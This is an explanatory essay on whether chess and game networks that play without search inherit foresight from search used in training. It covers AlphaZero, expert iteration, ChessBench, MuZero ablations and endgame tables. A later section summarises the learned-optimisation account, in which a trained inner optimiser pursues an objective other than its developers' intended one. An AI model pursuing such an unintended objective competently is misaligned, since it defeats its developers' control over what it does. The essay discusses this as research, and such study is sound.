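# Displaced foresight: whether search and simulation during training count as predicting consequences

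## The claim, the chess networks and the objection

Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves by search, which means examining possible moves, the replies to them and the moves that could follow, then playing the move that leads to the best results. Over the past decade, researchers have also trained neural networks that play very well without search, by taking in a position and outputting a move. People now cite these networks as evidence in a debate about AI risk, over whether a machine has to predict the consequences of its actions before it can be dangerously good at pursuing a goal.

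Some sceptics about AI risk argue that language models cannot cause harm on their own account. Walid Saba makes this argument about the GPT-4 generation of models in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?* He argues that an entity must devise a plan made of subgoals to cause such harm. Before it moves from one subgoal to the next, it must know that it has reached the first, so it must be able to tell what has become true. In Saba's view, language models cannot tell what is true, so they cannot carry out such a plan. A similar premise can lead to a different conclusion. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), the computer scientist LeCun thinks that acting without being able to predict the outcome "might be dangerous" in itself.

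The game networks are offered as a counterexample. In a forum question titled *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, the poster asks how well AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, plays with its search switched off, as evidence of how powerful an AI can be without searching. One reply cites AlphaZero's predecessor at Go. Without search, its network rated about 3,000 on the Elo scale, where higher is stronger, roughly 100 points below the program that had beaten the professional player Fan Hui. There has since been a more striking case in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play fast games against people at grandmaster level without explicit search.

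The objection appears in the same forum thread. One participant points out that AlphaZero does use search in training, "to generate a better player to learn from". Another replies that the final player does not use search. The grandmaster-level network similarly learned from numbers produced by Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. If the objection is right, such networks have foresight indirectly, through the search used to train them. "Displaced foresight" here means the prediction of consequences during training, when a policy later uses the results without repeating the prediction.

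No single paper sets out the whole exchange, and the people who contributed parts of it were often arguing about something else. In *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a discussion of DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, the original post denies that such training produces genuine causal reasoning. Someone asks in reply whether the search-free Go and chess policy also does no causal reasoning. That dispute was about progress towards general intelligence, not danger.

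### Policies, models and search

A policy is a rule or network that maps a situation to an action. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes it as a probability distribution over actions, given the task and everything observed so far. In chess, the situation is the position and the action is the move. A policy is search-free if it doesn't explore sequences of future moves when choosing an action.

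A predictive model, or world model, gives the state that follows from a given state and action. The rules of chess are a perfect predictive model of the board, since a position and a legal move determine the next position. But the rules don't determine which reply the opponent will choose, so tree search applies them to each possible move, each possible reply and each move after that. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side leads to about 900 lines of play, and two moves by each side lead to about 810,000.

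Engines therefore stop searching most lines long before the game ends and use a value estimate instead. This is a numerical forecast of the final result from a position or a move, such as a 70% chance of winning, and it doesn't include the steps that lead there.

Two training methods matter for the objection. In distillation, a network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which may be a human player, an engine or a search procedure. *Stop Regressing* (2024) describes this as amortising heavy computation, since the trainers run the search once and the network can then approximate its answer with little computation. In self-play, a program learns from games against itself. AlphaZero combines the two. It plays against itself, choosing moves with a search that draws on the current network, and training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of those games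 more closely.

### Three grades of prediction

"Predicting consequences" covers several different things. A system may simulate future states, so that it has the board after a capture and the board after the recapture. It may forecast only the result, giving a winning chance for the capture and nothing about how the game would go. Or it may name only a move, with no forecast attached. Ruoss and colleagues happened to build one policy of each kind, all trained on Stockfish's output:

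- State values: a program applies the rules to every legal move, and the network rates each resulting position. If T(s, a) is the position after move a in position s, and V is the network's estimate for the player whose turn it then is, the program plays the move with the lowest V(T(s, a)), the one that is worst for the opponent.
- Action values: the network takes the position and a candidate move together and returns an expected result, Q(s, a). The program plays the move with the highest Q and never computes the next position.
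- Behavioural cloning: the network learns only which move Stockfish preferred. It returns a probability for each move, and the program plays the most probable.

The grade applies to the network and the code around it together. A state-value network only forecasts results, and the few lines of code around it simulate one move ahead.

The grades also do not match the everyday contrast between reacting and deliberating. *Deliberation Everywhere* calls a system reactive if it proposes a single output, as a thermostat does, and deliberative if it evaluates several proposals. The action-value policy is deliberative by that test because it evaluates every legal move, but it does so without explicitly stepping from one board to the next.

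This matters because the grandmaster-level network is the action-value one. Anyone who counts a forecast of the result as a predicted consequence will conclude that this network predicts consequences every time it moves. For them, the counterexample has to rest on policies that only output a move, which also play well. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between programs in which the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a program built on AlphaZero's design, scored 2292 without search. Their own largest network scored 2299, a difference well inside the margin of error.

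### Planning before the game and planning at the board

The chess dispute takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. The field's standard textbook definition of planning covers any computation that takes a predictive model as input and produces or improves a policy. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe planning as a function that takes a model and a policy and returns a policy that is better according to that model. Neither definition specifies when the computation has to happen.

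Decision-time planning happens when the system has to act. It starts from the current state, works forward through the model, selects one action and usually discards its intermediate results. Background planning happens earlier. It uses the model to improve a stored policy or stored value estimates across many states, and the system later acts by looking up the answer. A driver who checks a map at every junction is using decision-time planning, while one who studied the map the evening before and left it at home is relying on background planning.

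AlphaZero's search can be both decision-time planning and background planning. During a training game, it is decision-time planning because it chooses the next move. For the finished network playing without search, those same training searches were background planning.

Other writers use the word more narrowly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, note that "planning" covers the use of models both in training and at decision time, but reserve the word for decision time. On their account, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets these sequences influence what it does. They do not require an explicit world model, so a network could qualify by doing this internally. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) had already examined whether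 an agent with no explicit model and no explicit simulation can count as planning, and reported that such an agent shows many of the behavioural signs.

So two people can agree on every fact about a search-free chess network and still disagree over the sentence "it plays well without planning". Planning helped to make the network by the textbook definition, but the network itself plans by the narrower definition only if something like search goes on inside it.

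### One table, four histories

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the difference between a policy and its history without a neural network. A complete strategy fits in a table of 4,520 rows, each giving one move for a position that can arise before the game is over. Here are four ways to fill it.

The first is exhaustive search. Score every finished board from the side of the player whose turn would come next: −1 if that player has lost, 0 for a draw. Then work backwards. An unfinished position is worth

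v(s) = max over a of −v(T(s, a)),

where the minus sign is there because whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. Enter the move that reaches the maximum. By the end the program has followed every line of play to its conclusion.

The second way is to copy. Someone who does not know the rules shows each position to a perfect player and writes down the answer.

The third is self-play on a computer. The program keeps a number Q(s, a) for every move in every position, starting at 0.5. It plays both sides, mostly choosing the move with the highest number and now and then a random one. After each game it adjusts the number for every move that occurred:

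Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[G − Q(s, a)].

G is 1 if the side that made the move won, 0.5 if it drew and 0 if it lost, and α is a small fraction that sets the pace of learning. After enough games, the move with the highest number in each position goes into the table. The update doesn't explore alternative lines or use the next board, but the computer had to work out every next board from the rules to produce the games it learned from.

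The fourth way uses the same arithmetic in real games against people, much as MENACE, Donald Michie's learning machine of matchboxes and beads, did in the 1960s. The opponent makes a mark on paper and the learner receives the resulting position, so nothing in the learner produces the next board any longer.

The four methods can produce identical tables if the learners try every position often enough, the random moves become rare, the human opponents are good enough to punish mistakes, and all four methods use the same rule for choosing between equally good moves. In that case, you can't tell from a finished table which method filled it.

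The tables still have different histories. The first was made by exhaustive search, which predicts consequences explicitly. The history of the second depends on how the perfect player chose its moves. It may have calculated them carefully or looked them up in another table, in which case the same question applies to that table. The third is harder to classify. The program's rules give the next state for each state and action, so strictly by the definition a predictive model took part in the training, but the learner used the program only to play games. In the fourth case, the learner predicted no future boards, although its human opponents presumably looked ahead when they chose their replies.

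Chess differs from this example because nobody can list all its positions in a table. Ruoss and colleagues point out that virtually every new game contains boards absent from the training data, so a network has to compute an answer for them. Unlike reading a row from a table, this computation might include look-ahead, meaning that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. The fact that no search program runs around the network does not settle whether it looks ahead.

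### The run-time claim and the whole-history claim

The tables show the difference between two claims that are easy to confuse. The run-time claim is that a system can be dangerously competent without predicting consequences while it acts. The whole-history claim is that such competence can arise without any prediction of consequences at any stage of the system's development.

The objection from training does not refute the run-time claim. All four tables play the same moves, and learning that exhaustive search filled one of them would not help an opponent beat it. Anyone who raises the objection already accepts that the prediction is over by the time the network plays. Evidence of look-ahead inside the networks would be a much more serious problem for the claim.

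The objection weakens the case for the whole-history claim, because a network distilled from a search engine cannot be an example of competence that arose without prediction. But it does not show that no examples exist, and the table learned from games against people is still a candidate. If the whole-history claim were false, a developer could in principle rule out dangerous competence by keeping search, simulation and far-sighted teachers out of training, but if it is true, that precaution could fail.

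Saba's argument is about what an entity must do while it pursues its goal, so the run-time claim is the one that contradicts it. The chess networks answer only half of that argument. A search-free network can win a long game without an explicit plan, but it receives a complete and correct position before every move, so it never has to find out for itself whether a step has succeeded. Agents outside games seldom get such complete and reliable information. Strength at chess is also not enough to show that a system is dangerous, which needs a separate argument. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) offers part of one. It accepts that agents trained without a model cannot predict what their actions will change, but holds that they can still act intentionally, and adds that a prohibition such as "do not lie" would be hard to convey to them.

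A mathematical result complicates both claims for more versatile systems. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its surroundings. The proof recovers that model from the agent's policy and its goals. A network trained only to win at chess has one goal, so the theorem does not obviously apply to it. Even when an outsider can extract a model from an agent's policy, the agent may not use that model when it acts.

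## The view that the foresight was moved into training

When the grandmaster-level chess network appeared, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* suggested retitling the work "What would Stockfish Do?", arguing that the method would not work without Stockfish's search. The comment also described the method as compiling "system 2 to system 1", which means turning slow, deliberate reasoning into fast intuition.

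The evidence for this objection extends beyond one network that learned from one engine. For the main methods of training strong search-free policies, one can identify the step at which search results enter the network, and researchers have measured how much the network gains from them.

### How the results of search enter the network

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was trained. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value estimate between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win). During training, AlphaZero chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the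 tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for each move along the way.

At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the move's average result so far, p(a) is the probability that the network gave it, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, N(s) is the total for the position, and c is a constant. Early simulations mostly try moves to which the network gave high probability. Later ones increasingly try moves whose continuations have turned out well.

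AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move in training. It then calculates the share of simulations that began with each available move, and the network learns to match those shares. This method is still in use. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the same training target in its account of AlphaZero, and notes that this target is available as soon as the search ends, while the target for the value estimate is available only when the game ends.

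Suppose a position has three legal moves:

| Move | Network's probability | Simulations | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 120 | 15% |
| B | 30% | 640 | 80% |
| C | 10% | 40 | 5% |

The network preferred A, which might be a capture that looks attractive. The search found that A's continuations went worse than B's and spent most of its simulations on B. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between the target π and the network's probabilities p, which is −Σ π(a) ln p(a). Before training, this is

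0.15 × 0.511 + 0.80 × 1.204 + 0.05 × 2.303 = 1.155 nats,

a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the network came to match the target exactly, the figure would fall to 0.613 nats. It can't fall further, because that is the entropy of the target itself. The adjustment raises the network's raw score for B in proportion to 0.50, the gap between 80% and 30%, and lowers the scores for A and C in proportion to 0.45 and 0.05. A single example has only a small effect, since the same parameters serve every position.

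The target leaves out most of what happened in the search. The 800 simulations may have found the exact reply that spoils move A, but the network receives only three percentages. The target also partly reflects the network's earlier ratings of the moves. If c is 1 and the averages stay constant, these visit counts imply that B's average result was about 0.13 better than A's and about 0.06 better than C's. So C did better than A in the search but received a third as many visits because the network had initially rated it so low. Further rounds of search and training can correct this.

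Search seems to have taken up much of the computing in AlphaZero's training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to generate the training games, in which every move required a search, and 64 second-generation chips to train the networks.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave this kind of training its general form and called it expert iteration. They developed it independently of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero descends. The "expert" is a slow tree search and the "apprentice" is a fast network. Each round has four steps:

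1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the results.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches in the next round, which makes the expert stronger.

The teacher here improves along with the pupil, whereas in ordinary distillation the teacher stays the same and the pupil can do little better than match it. Anthony and colleagues found that later apprentice networks, without doing any searching, comfortably outplayed the tree-search experts from earlier in training.

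Their experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, on a 9×9 board. They started with a plain search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and finished each simulated game with random moves. One network learned only which move this search chose in each of 100,000 positions, while another learned what share of the search's visits each move received. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7% respectively, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training penalises the network less for confusing them and gives more weight to decisions that matter.

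After training on three further batches of 100,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search it was trained on, which is too close to half to show that either was better. This is an unusually literal case of displaced foresight, since one pass through the network replaced 10,000 simulations per move with no measurable loss of strength. That search was a fairly weak player, though, and stronger searches have been harder to match.

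Anthony and colleagues then used the network inside the search. The combination won 97% of its games against the original search, whereas doubling the original's simulations gave a win rate of 56%. They also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy based on the results of its games, without tree search. Both methods started from the same network, and expert iteration reached stronger play faster.

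### How much the planning contributed

A comparison between two training methods does not show how much of the result is due to planning. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested this more directly in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) by removing search from different parts of a single method, MuZero. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own predictive model instead of receiving the rules. The eight tasks included 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robot control. The scores below are medians on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full version of MuZero.

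| Where MuZero used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step predictions for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute the training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| In training and when acting afterwards | 100% |

An agent that had planned only in training therefore kept about nine-tenths of the full system's performance. This is probably the best experimental support for the view that training can take over the work of planning. Besides improving the targets, search led the agent to better situations during training, and the agent learned from what it met there. The visit-count mechanism doesn't cover this second effect, which mattered more than the improved targets in five of the eight tasks, including both Atari games.

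Two findings complicate this view. Search at the time of acting still made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. And during training, planning only two steps ahead was enough for reasonable performance, even in Go and Sokoban. Such shallow search probably works because each search ends in value estimates that earlier rounds of training have already improved, so short predictions build on one another. If so, the trained policy may be far-sighted even though no single search looked far ahead.

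Even the agent in the top row used one-step predictions from a model, so its 46.7% doesn't measure what learning can achieve without any prediction.

### ChessBench

The chess experiment by Ruoss and colleagues makes the teacher's contribution easier to isolate. Their network never played a game during training, and everything it learned about good moves came from Stockfish's labels.

The team built a dataset called ChessBench from 10 million human games played on the website Lichess in February 2023, which contained about 530 million different positions. They gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to evaluate each legal move in each position, producing 15.3 billion labels. This would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days, or 24 years. They converted Stockfish's scores into winning chances with the formula 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368208·x)), where x is the advantage in hundredths of a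 pawn. A one-pawn advantage, for example, gives a winning chance of 59%. They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin.

The team compared its three training targets (state values, action values and the best move) on small networks with 9 million parameters. When all three learned from the same games, the action-value policy finished 235 Elo points ahead of the state-value policy and 492 ahead of the policy that copied moves. Much of that lead came from having more training examples, since a typical position provides about 30 action values but only one state value. With 40 million examples each, the two value-based policies were about equal, and both were about 250 points stronger than the policy that copied moves.

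Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this remaining gap comes from information missing from the best-move label. A choice among 30 moves can carry at most 4.9 bits of information, compared with 7 for a choice among 128 bins. In the Hex experiment, too, the network that learned visit shares was stronger than the one that learned single moves. We would expect both results if these networks get their strength from what the teacher's search found.

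The largest network had 270 million parameters. In a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, the team recorded these Elo ratings:

| Program | Most probable move | Best value estimate | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' 270M network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | – | – | 2711 |

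AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move when searching. In the middle column, those two programs choose moves by state values, while the 270M network uses action values.

The network finished 412 Elo points below its teacher, which means it would score about 9% in games between them under the standard Elo formula. Searching during games also still helped networks that had learned from search, adding 440 points to Leela's better search-free result and 478 to AlphaZero's. The networks came closer on puzzles, where a program has to find every move of the solution. The 270M network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish.

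Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memorization can't explain this result. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network has learned to approximate Stockfish's search-based algorithm, though it need not follow the same steps.

### What the transfer lost

The team had to work around two weaknesses in the network's play. One was that it couldn't tell when a game was about to meet the rule that allows a draw if the same position occurs three times, because it received almost no information about earlier moves. The team added a check that set a move's winning chance to 50% if it would trigger the rule, but the program still couldn't avoid a repetition several moves in advance.

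The other weakness appeared in won positions. When Stockfish sees a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. The team converted all of these to a winning chance of 100%, so a mate in three and a mate in five got the same value. With several winning moves to choose from, the program could start on one plan and switch to another on the next move. It sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won.

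To reduce this, the team brought Stockfish back for positions where the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%. The program checked that assessment against Stockfish's evaluation and, if they agreed, played Stockfish's choice among the five.

The program that played on Lichess therefore used some search, so it isn't a pure counterexample. The network still had to reach a winning position on its own, so the fallback can't account for most of the program's strength. But sceptics say that carrying a plan through to the end is the sort of thing that requires foresight, and the network needed help with that. The episode also shows a limit on displaced foresight. Stockfish had calculated how far away the mate was, but the labels didn't include this, so the network couldn't learn it.

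The losses to other programs also suggest that approximate knowledge of what a calculation would show was often not enough against opponents that calculate precisely. Experienced players who reviewed the games found that most were lost through a single tactical blunder.

### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

The 270M network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* questions whether the higher rating shows grandmaster-level play. Grandmasters need a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and the post suggests that Lichess ratings run perhaps 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ratings for players of the same skill, and possibly more at the top. The human opponents had also chosen to play a program, so they may not be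 typical players. The post mentions Yoav Goldberg's criticism of how the team represented the game, but doesn't consider those problems severe, since a player can reach grandmaster level without knowing the repetition rule.

One of the researchers replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and lost only 2 of its 365 games against people. The critic accepted this and updated the post.

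Another reader argued that the claim of grandmaster-level play should specify blitz, because a player that does no search gets no better with more time to think. The reply doesn't answer this point. Silver and colleagues had shown that AlphaZero with search gets stronger as its thinking time increases. If a search-free policy's foresight comes from training, the amount is fixed when training ends, so the policy can't apply more of it to a hard position than to an easy one. Ruoss and colleagues limit the claim to games against people.

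### Whether the method needs a strong teacher

In discussing safety, Ruoss and colleagues conclude that their method has very limited potential to introduce substantial unknown capabilities quickly. The method needs a "strong oracle" to supply the labels, and the trained network is unlikely to do much better than that oracle.

Moving the foresight into training would be reassuring if every strong search-free policy came from a fixed teacher, because a dangerous policy could then appear only after a system at least as capable already existed. Expert iteration still relies on prediction during training, but it doesn't need an existing strong player. AlphaZero began with random parameters and the rules of chess, and with search it was outperforming Stockfish within four hours of training. Ruoss and colleagues draw the same contrast, and say that their reassurance applies particularly in comparison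 with self-play and reinforcement learning.

Since ChessBench, search-free chess has advanced mainly through networks that retain more of what search provides. The Leela project replied to DeepMind within weeks by testing its own networks on 1,000 difficult puzzles, and the newest ones solved more of them than DeepMind's 270M network had (Lc0, 2024). Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained a network of 243 million parameters that was rated 2347 when playing its most probable move and 2385 when choosing by value, on a scale that fixed DeepMind's network at 2299. Playing its most probable move took about a thirtieth of the computation that DeepMind's network used per move.

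This network also learned from a teacher that searched, an older network that had played 500 million games against itself, examining 600 positions per move. The gain came largely from a better representation of how squares relate to one another. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that Leela's earlier networks passed information between neighbouring squares, so they tended to miss connections between distant pieces. Matovic, in *Lc0 Blog Post*, quotes the project's estimate that the new design added nearly 300 Elo points in play without search. How much foresight ends up in a policy therefore depends on the network's design as well as its teacher.

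These 2024 figures probably understate the strength of search-free chess in 2026. The best search-free play in them is rated around 2400 on this scale, about 300 points below DeepMind's Stockfish teacher and more than 400 below Leela with search.

### An exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search during play in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at many stages of training, and had them play each other. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the size of each saved network's search during play, from 1 position to 512.

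For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to be just as strong. This held even when the search covered a single position, which amounts to using the network alone. At that rate, a player trained with 100 times as much computation could use 225 times less computation per move.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected computation during play to be much more effective than the same amount during training. Jones's explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that might arise.

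Training more so that each move needs less search can save computation overall, because training happens only once. Suppose the original training used as much computation as a million moves with search. Ten times as much training would add the equivalent of nine million such moves, and each later move would need a fifteenth of the computation it did before. The savings would make up for the extra training after about 9.6 million moves, which is not many for a widely used system. Developers therefore have an economic reason, unrelated to this debate, to move planning into training.

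Jones's figure supports the view that planning in advance and planning on the spot are partly interchangeable. But it compares total computation in training with total computation during play, and more training meant larger networks and longer runs as well as more searching. It therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from foresight, which the MuZero experiment was better able to test. Hex on a 9×9 board is also small enough for programs to play perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows with training computation in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. That is a separate finding from how much computation during play a given amount of training can replace, which may be different in chess.

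### Block's machine and the improbable table

The experiments show that planning during training improves a policy, but they don't settle whose foresight the finished policy displays. Two arguments from the philosophy of mind are relevant to that question.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible conversation of limited length by looking up its lines. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the exchange so far and produces the next line. Block concluded that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. He argued that intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour, so behaviour alone can't establish it.

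The noughts-and-crosses table filled by exhaustive search is a machine of this kind, and similar tables exist for chess endgames with few pieces. By Block's reasoning, whoever or whatever did the search had the foresight, and the table has none. This supports part of the objection, because making far-sighted moves doesn't prove that a player has foresight.

Block's case doesn't support the objection to the run-time claim, since on his account the table plays well with no foresight of its own. A different argument is needed to show that a search-free network predicts consequences through inheritance from its teacher. Block's case also fits the networks imperfectly, because his machine only retrieves stored answers, while the networks have to compute theirs.

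In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a similar device, a giant lookup table that reproduces everything a particular person would say and do, but he asks where it came from. A table covering conversations of just twenty remarks, with ten words each from a vocabulary of 850, would need about 7.6 × 10^585 entries. Almost no table of that size would produce anything like human conversation. One that did would be extremely improbable, and Yudkowsky's rule is to ask what made the improbable thing happen.

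The obvious explanation for the table's entries is that someone computed them from a description of a human brain. The table's remarks about consciousness would then come from a conscious process, much as the words from a telephone come from the person at the other end. If someone instead picked the table out of an enormous collection, the source of the remarks is whatever was able to recognise the right table. If the table arose purely by chance, Yudkowsky accepts that it wouldn't be conscious.

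The same rule applies to chess. If each of 40 positions had 30 legal moves and only one good one, a player choosing at random would get all 40 right about once in 10^59 attempts. Real positions often have several good moves, but a policy that plays well throughout still needs an explanation. Ruoss and colleagues' 270M network learned from Stockfish's search. Stockfish's own evaluation network learned from an earlier version of the engine that relied on human chess knowledge, so some of the foresight in the 270M network may have come from people.

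Yudkowsky's rule establishes that a good policy must have got its information about good moves from somewhere, but not that the source predicted anything. The noughts-and-crosses table that learned from games against people was just as improbable as the one filled by exhaustive search, yet it came from a record of which moves had led to wins. To show that a policy's competence came from prediction, one has to find a predictor in its history. The histories of AlphaZero, Leela and the ChessBench network all contain one.

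## The view that only the deployed system matters

Even if the objection is right about every network described so far, and all their foresight came from searches that ended before their first rated game, the run-time claim would still hold. People who face a harmful system deal with the finished product, and it makes no difference to them whether the calculations behind its actions happened a second ago or a year ago. The forum participant who answered that AlphaZero's final player does not use search was making the same point about chess.

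Endgame tables are a better test of the argument than neural networks because they consist only of stored results, whereas a neural network may still be calculating internally.

### Perfect play from a table

An endgame table covers every legal position with a particular small set of pieces, and gives the result of each one if both sides play perfectly. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues, in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, point out that these values are exact, unlike an engine's estimates. A program fills the table by working backwards from checkmate:

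1. It lists every position in which the player to move is in checkmate. These are losses.
2. It adds to the wins every position from which the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It adds to the losses every position in which the player to move has legal moves, but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until they produce nothing new. Every position left over is a draw.

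The ending of king and queen against king has only about 40,000 positions. Larger tables depend on smaller ones because a capture leaves fewer pieces, and tables with pawns also depend on the tables for the pieces those pawns can promote to. According to *Op1*, an article on the free chess website Lichess, the table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn requires 175 eight-piece endings to cover every possible sequence of promotions.

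The largest complete set of chess endgame tables, Syzygy, covers positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 424 trillion different legal positions with seven pieces, and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, as revoof reported in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The work took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads.

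A program that plays from these tables never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. In the longest seven-piece win, the defender can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before the attacker makes a winning capture. Lichess has since added a table for some eight-piece positions, which covers a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move, which can now be looked up immediately in the table.

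The tables also avoid a weakness that made the ChessBench network fail to win some games from winning positions. That network's labels didn't record how far away checkmate was, whereas Syzygy records the distance to the next winning capture, pawn move or mate. revoof notes that an engine needs these distances to convert complicated endings reliably. A program can carry out a win lasting hundreds of moves without representing a plan, by choosing a move that reduces the distance each turn. This contradicts Saba's premise about subgoals even more directly than the chess networks do, though here too the program always receives the complete position.

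A program that uses the tables still looks one move ahead, as the state-value policy does. The tables store the values of positions, so the program has to look up each position it could move to and compare the values. Storing the best move for each position instead would remove even this step.

### Optimised systems and optimisers

Even if the deployed system is what causes harm, its inner workings may matter as well as its behaviour. An influential account of AI risk starts from the inner workings. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents.

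Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap as their contrasting case, taken from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which treats agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. The cap keeps water in the bottle, and somebody chose its design for that reason, but the optimiser was the designer, because the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They therefore distinguish a system's purpose, which is what somebody optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything.

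By this definition, an endgame table has a purpose but no goal. The code that reads the table and the code around the action-value network are borderline cases, because both compare the available moves by an explicit score. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post about the kinds of program that training tends to produce, treats search as a matter of degree, where a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Comparing 30 moves would put both programs near the bottom of that scale.

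Hubinger and colleagues partly agree with this view. They write that once training ends, a learned program's output no longer depends on the objective that its developers trained it on. They look inside the program to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. An optimiser works out its behaviour from its own objective, so they expect it to keep pursuing that objective even where training offers little guidance. If that objective differs from the one its developers intended, the optimiser could act competently towards the wrong end.

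Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that their underlying worry is a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they do not say that only optimisers are dangerous. They assume that search is enough to produce such coherence, but acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Endgame tables suggest that it isn't necessary. Someone who knows only that a program always gets the best available result can predict how any game from the table will end if the opponent also plays perfectly, without seeing any of the entries. The equivalent prediction for a bottle cap is that it will behave like a bottle cap, which Hubinger and colleagues remark isn't worth knowing.

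### Controllers that do not search

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that the bottle cap example makes the definition look more reasonable than it is. The definition rightly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants.

Demski divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and keep the best, and only the final choice matters. Training a neural network is an example. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile follows a single path, and every adjustment affects where it can go next. Demski then compares several systems:

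- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or means of acting, and does one job very predictably.
- A thermostat senses an error and corrects it. More complex systems of this kind could have many sensors and responses, with no single part that represents the target.
- A plant resembles a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, with no apparent target represented anywhere.
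- A guided missile may have a simple model of its surroundings, which it uses to track the target, but probably steers by formula without searching.
- A chess engine is a controller with a selection process inside it, since it has to play one good game and does so by comparing many possible moves.

If Demski's tentative description is right, the missile predicts where its target is going without comparing alternative courses. In that case, a system can predict without searching, though people in the chess debate often treat the two as the same thing. Showing that a network does no search therefore does not establish that it predicts nothing while it acts.

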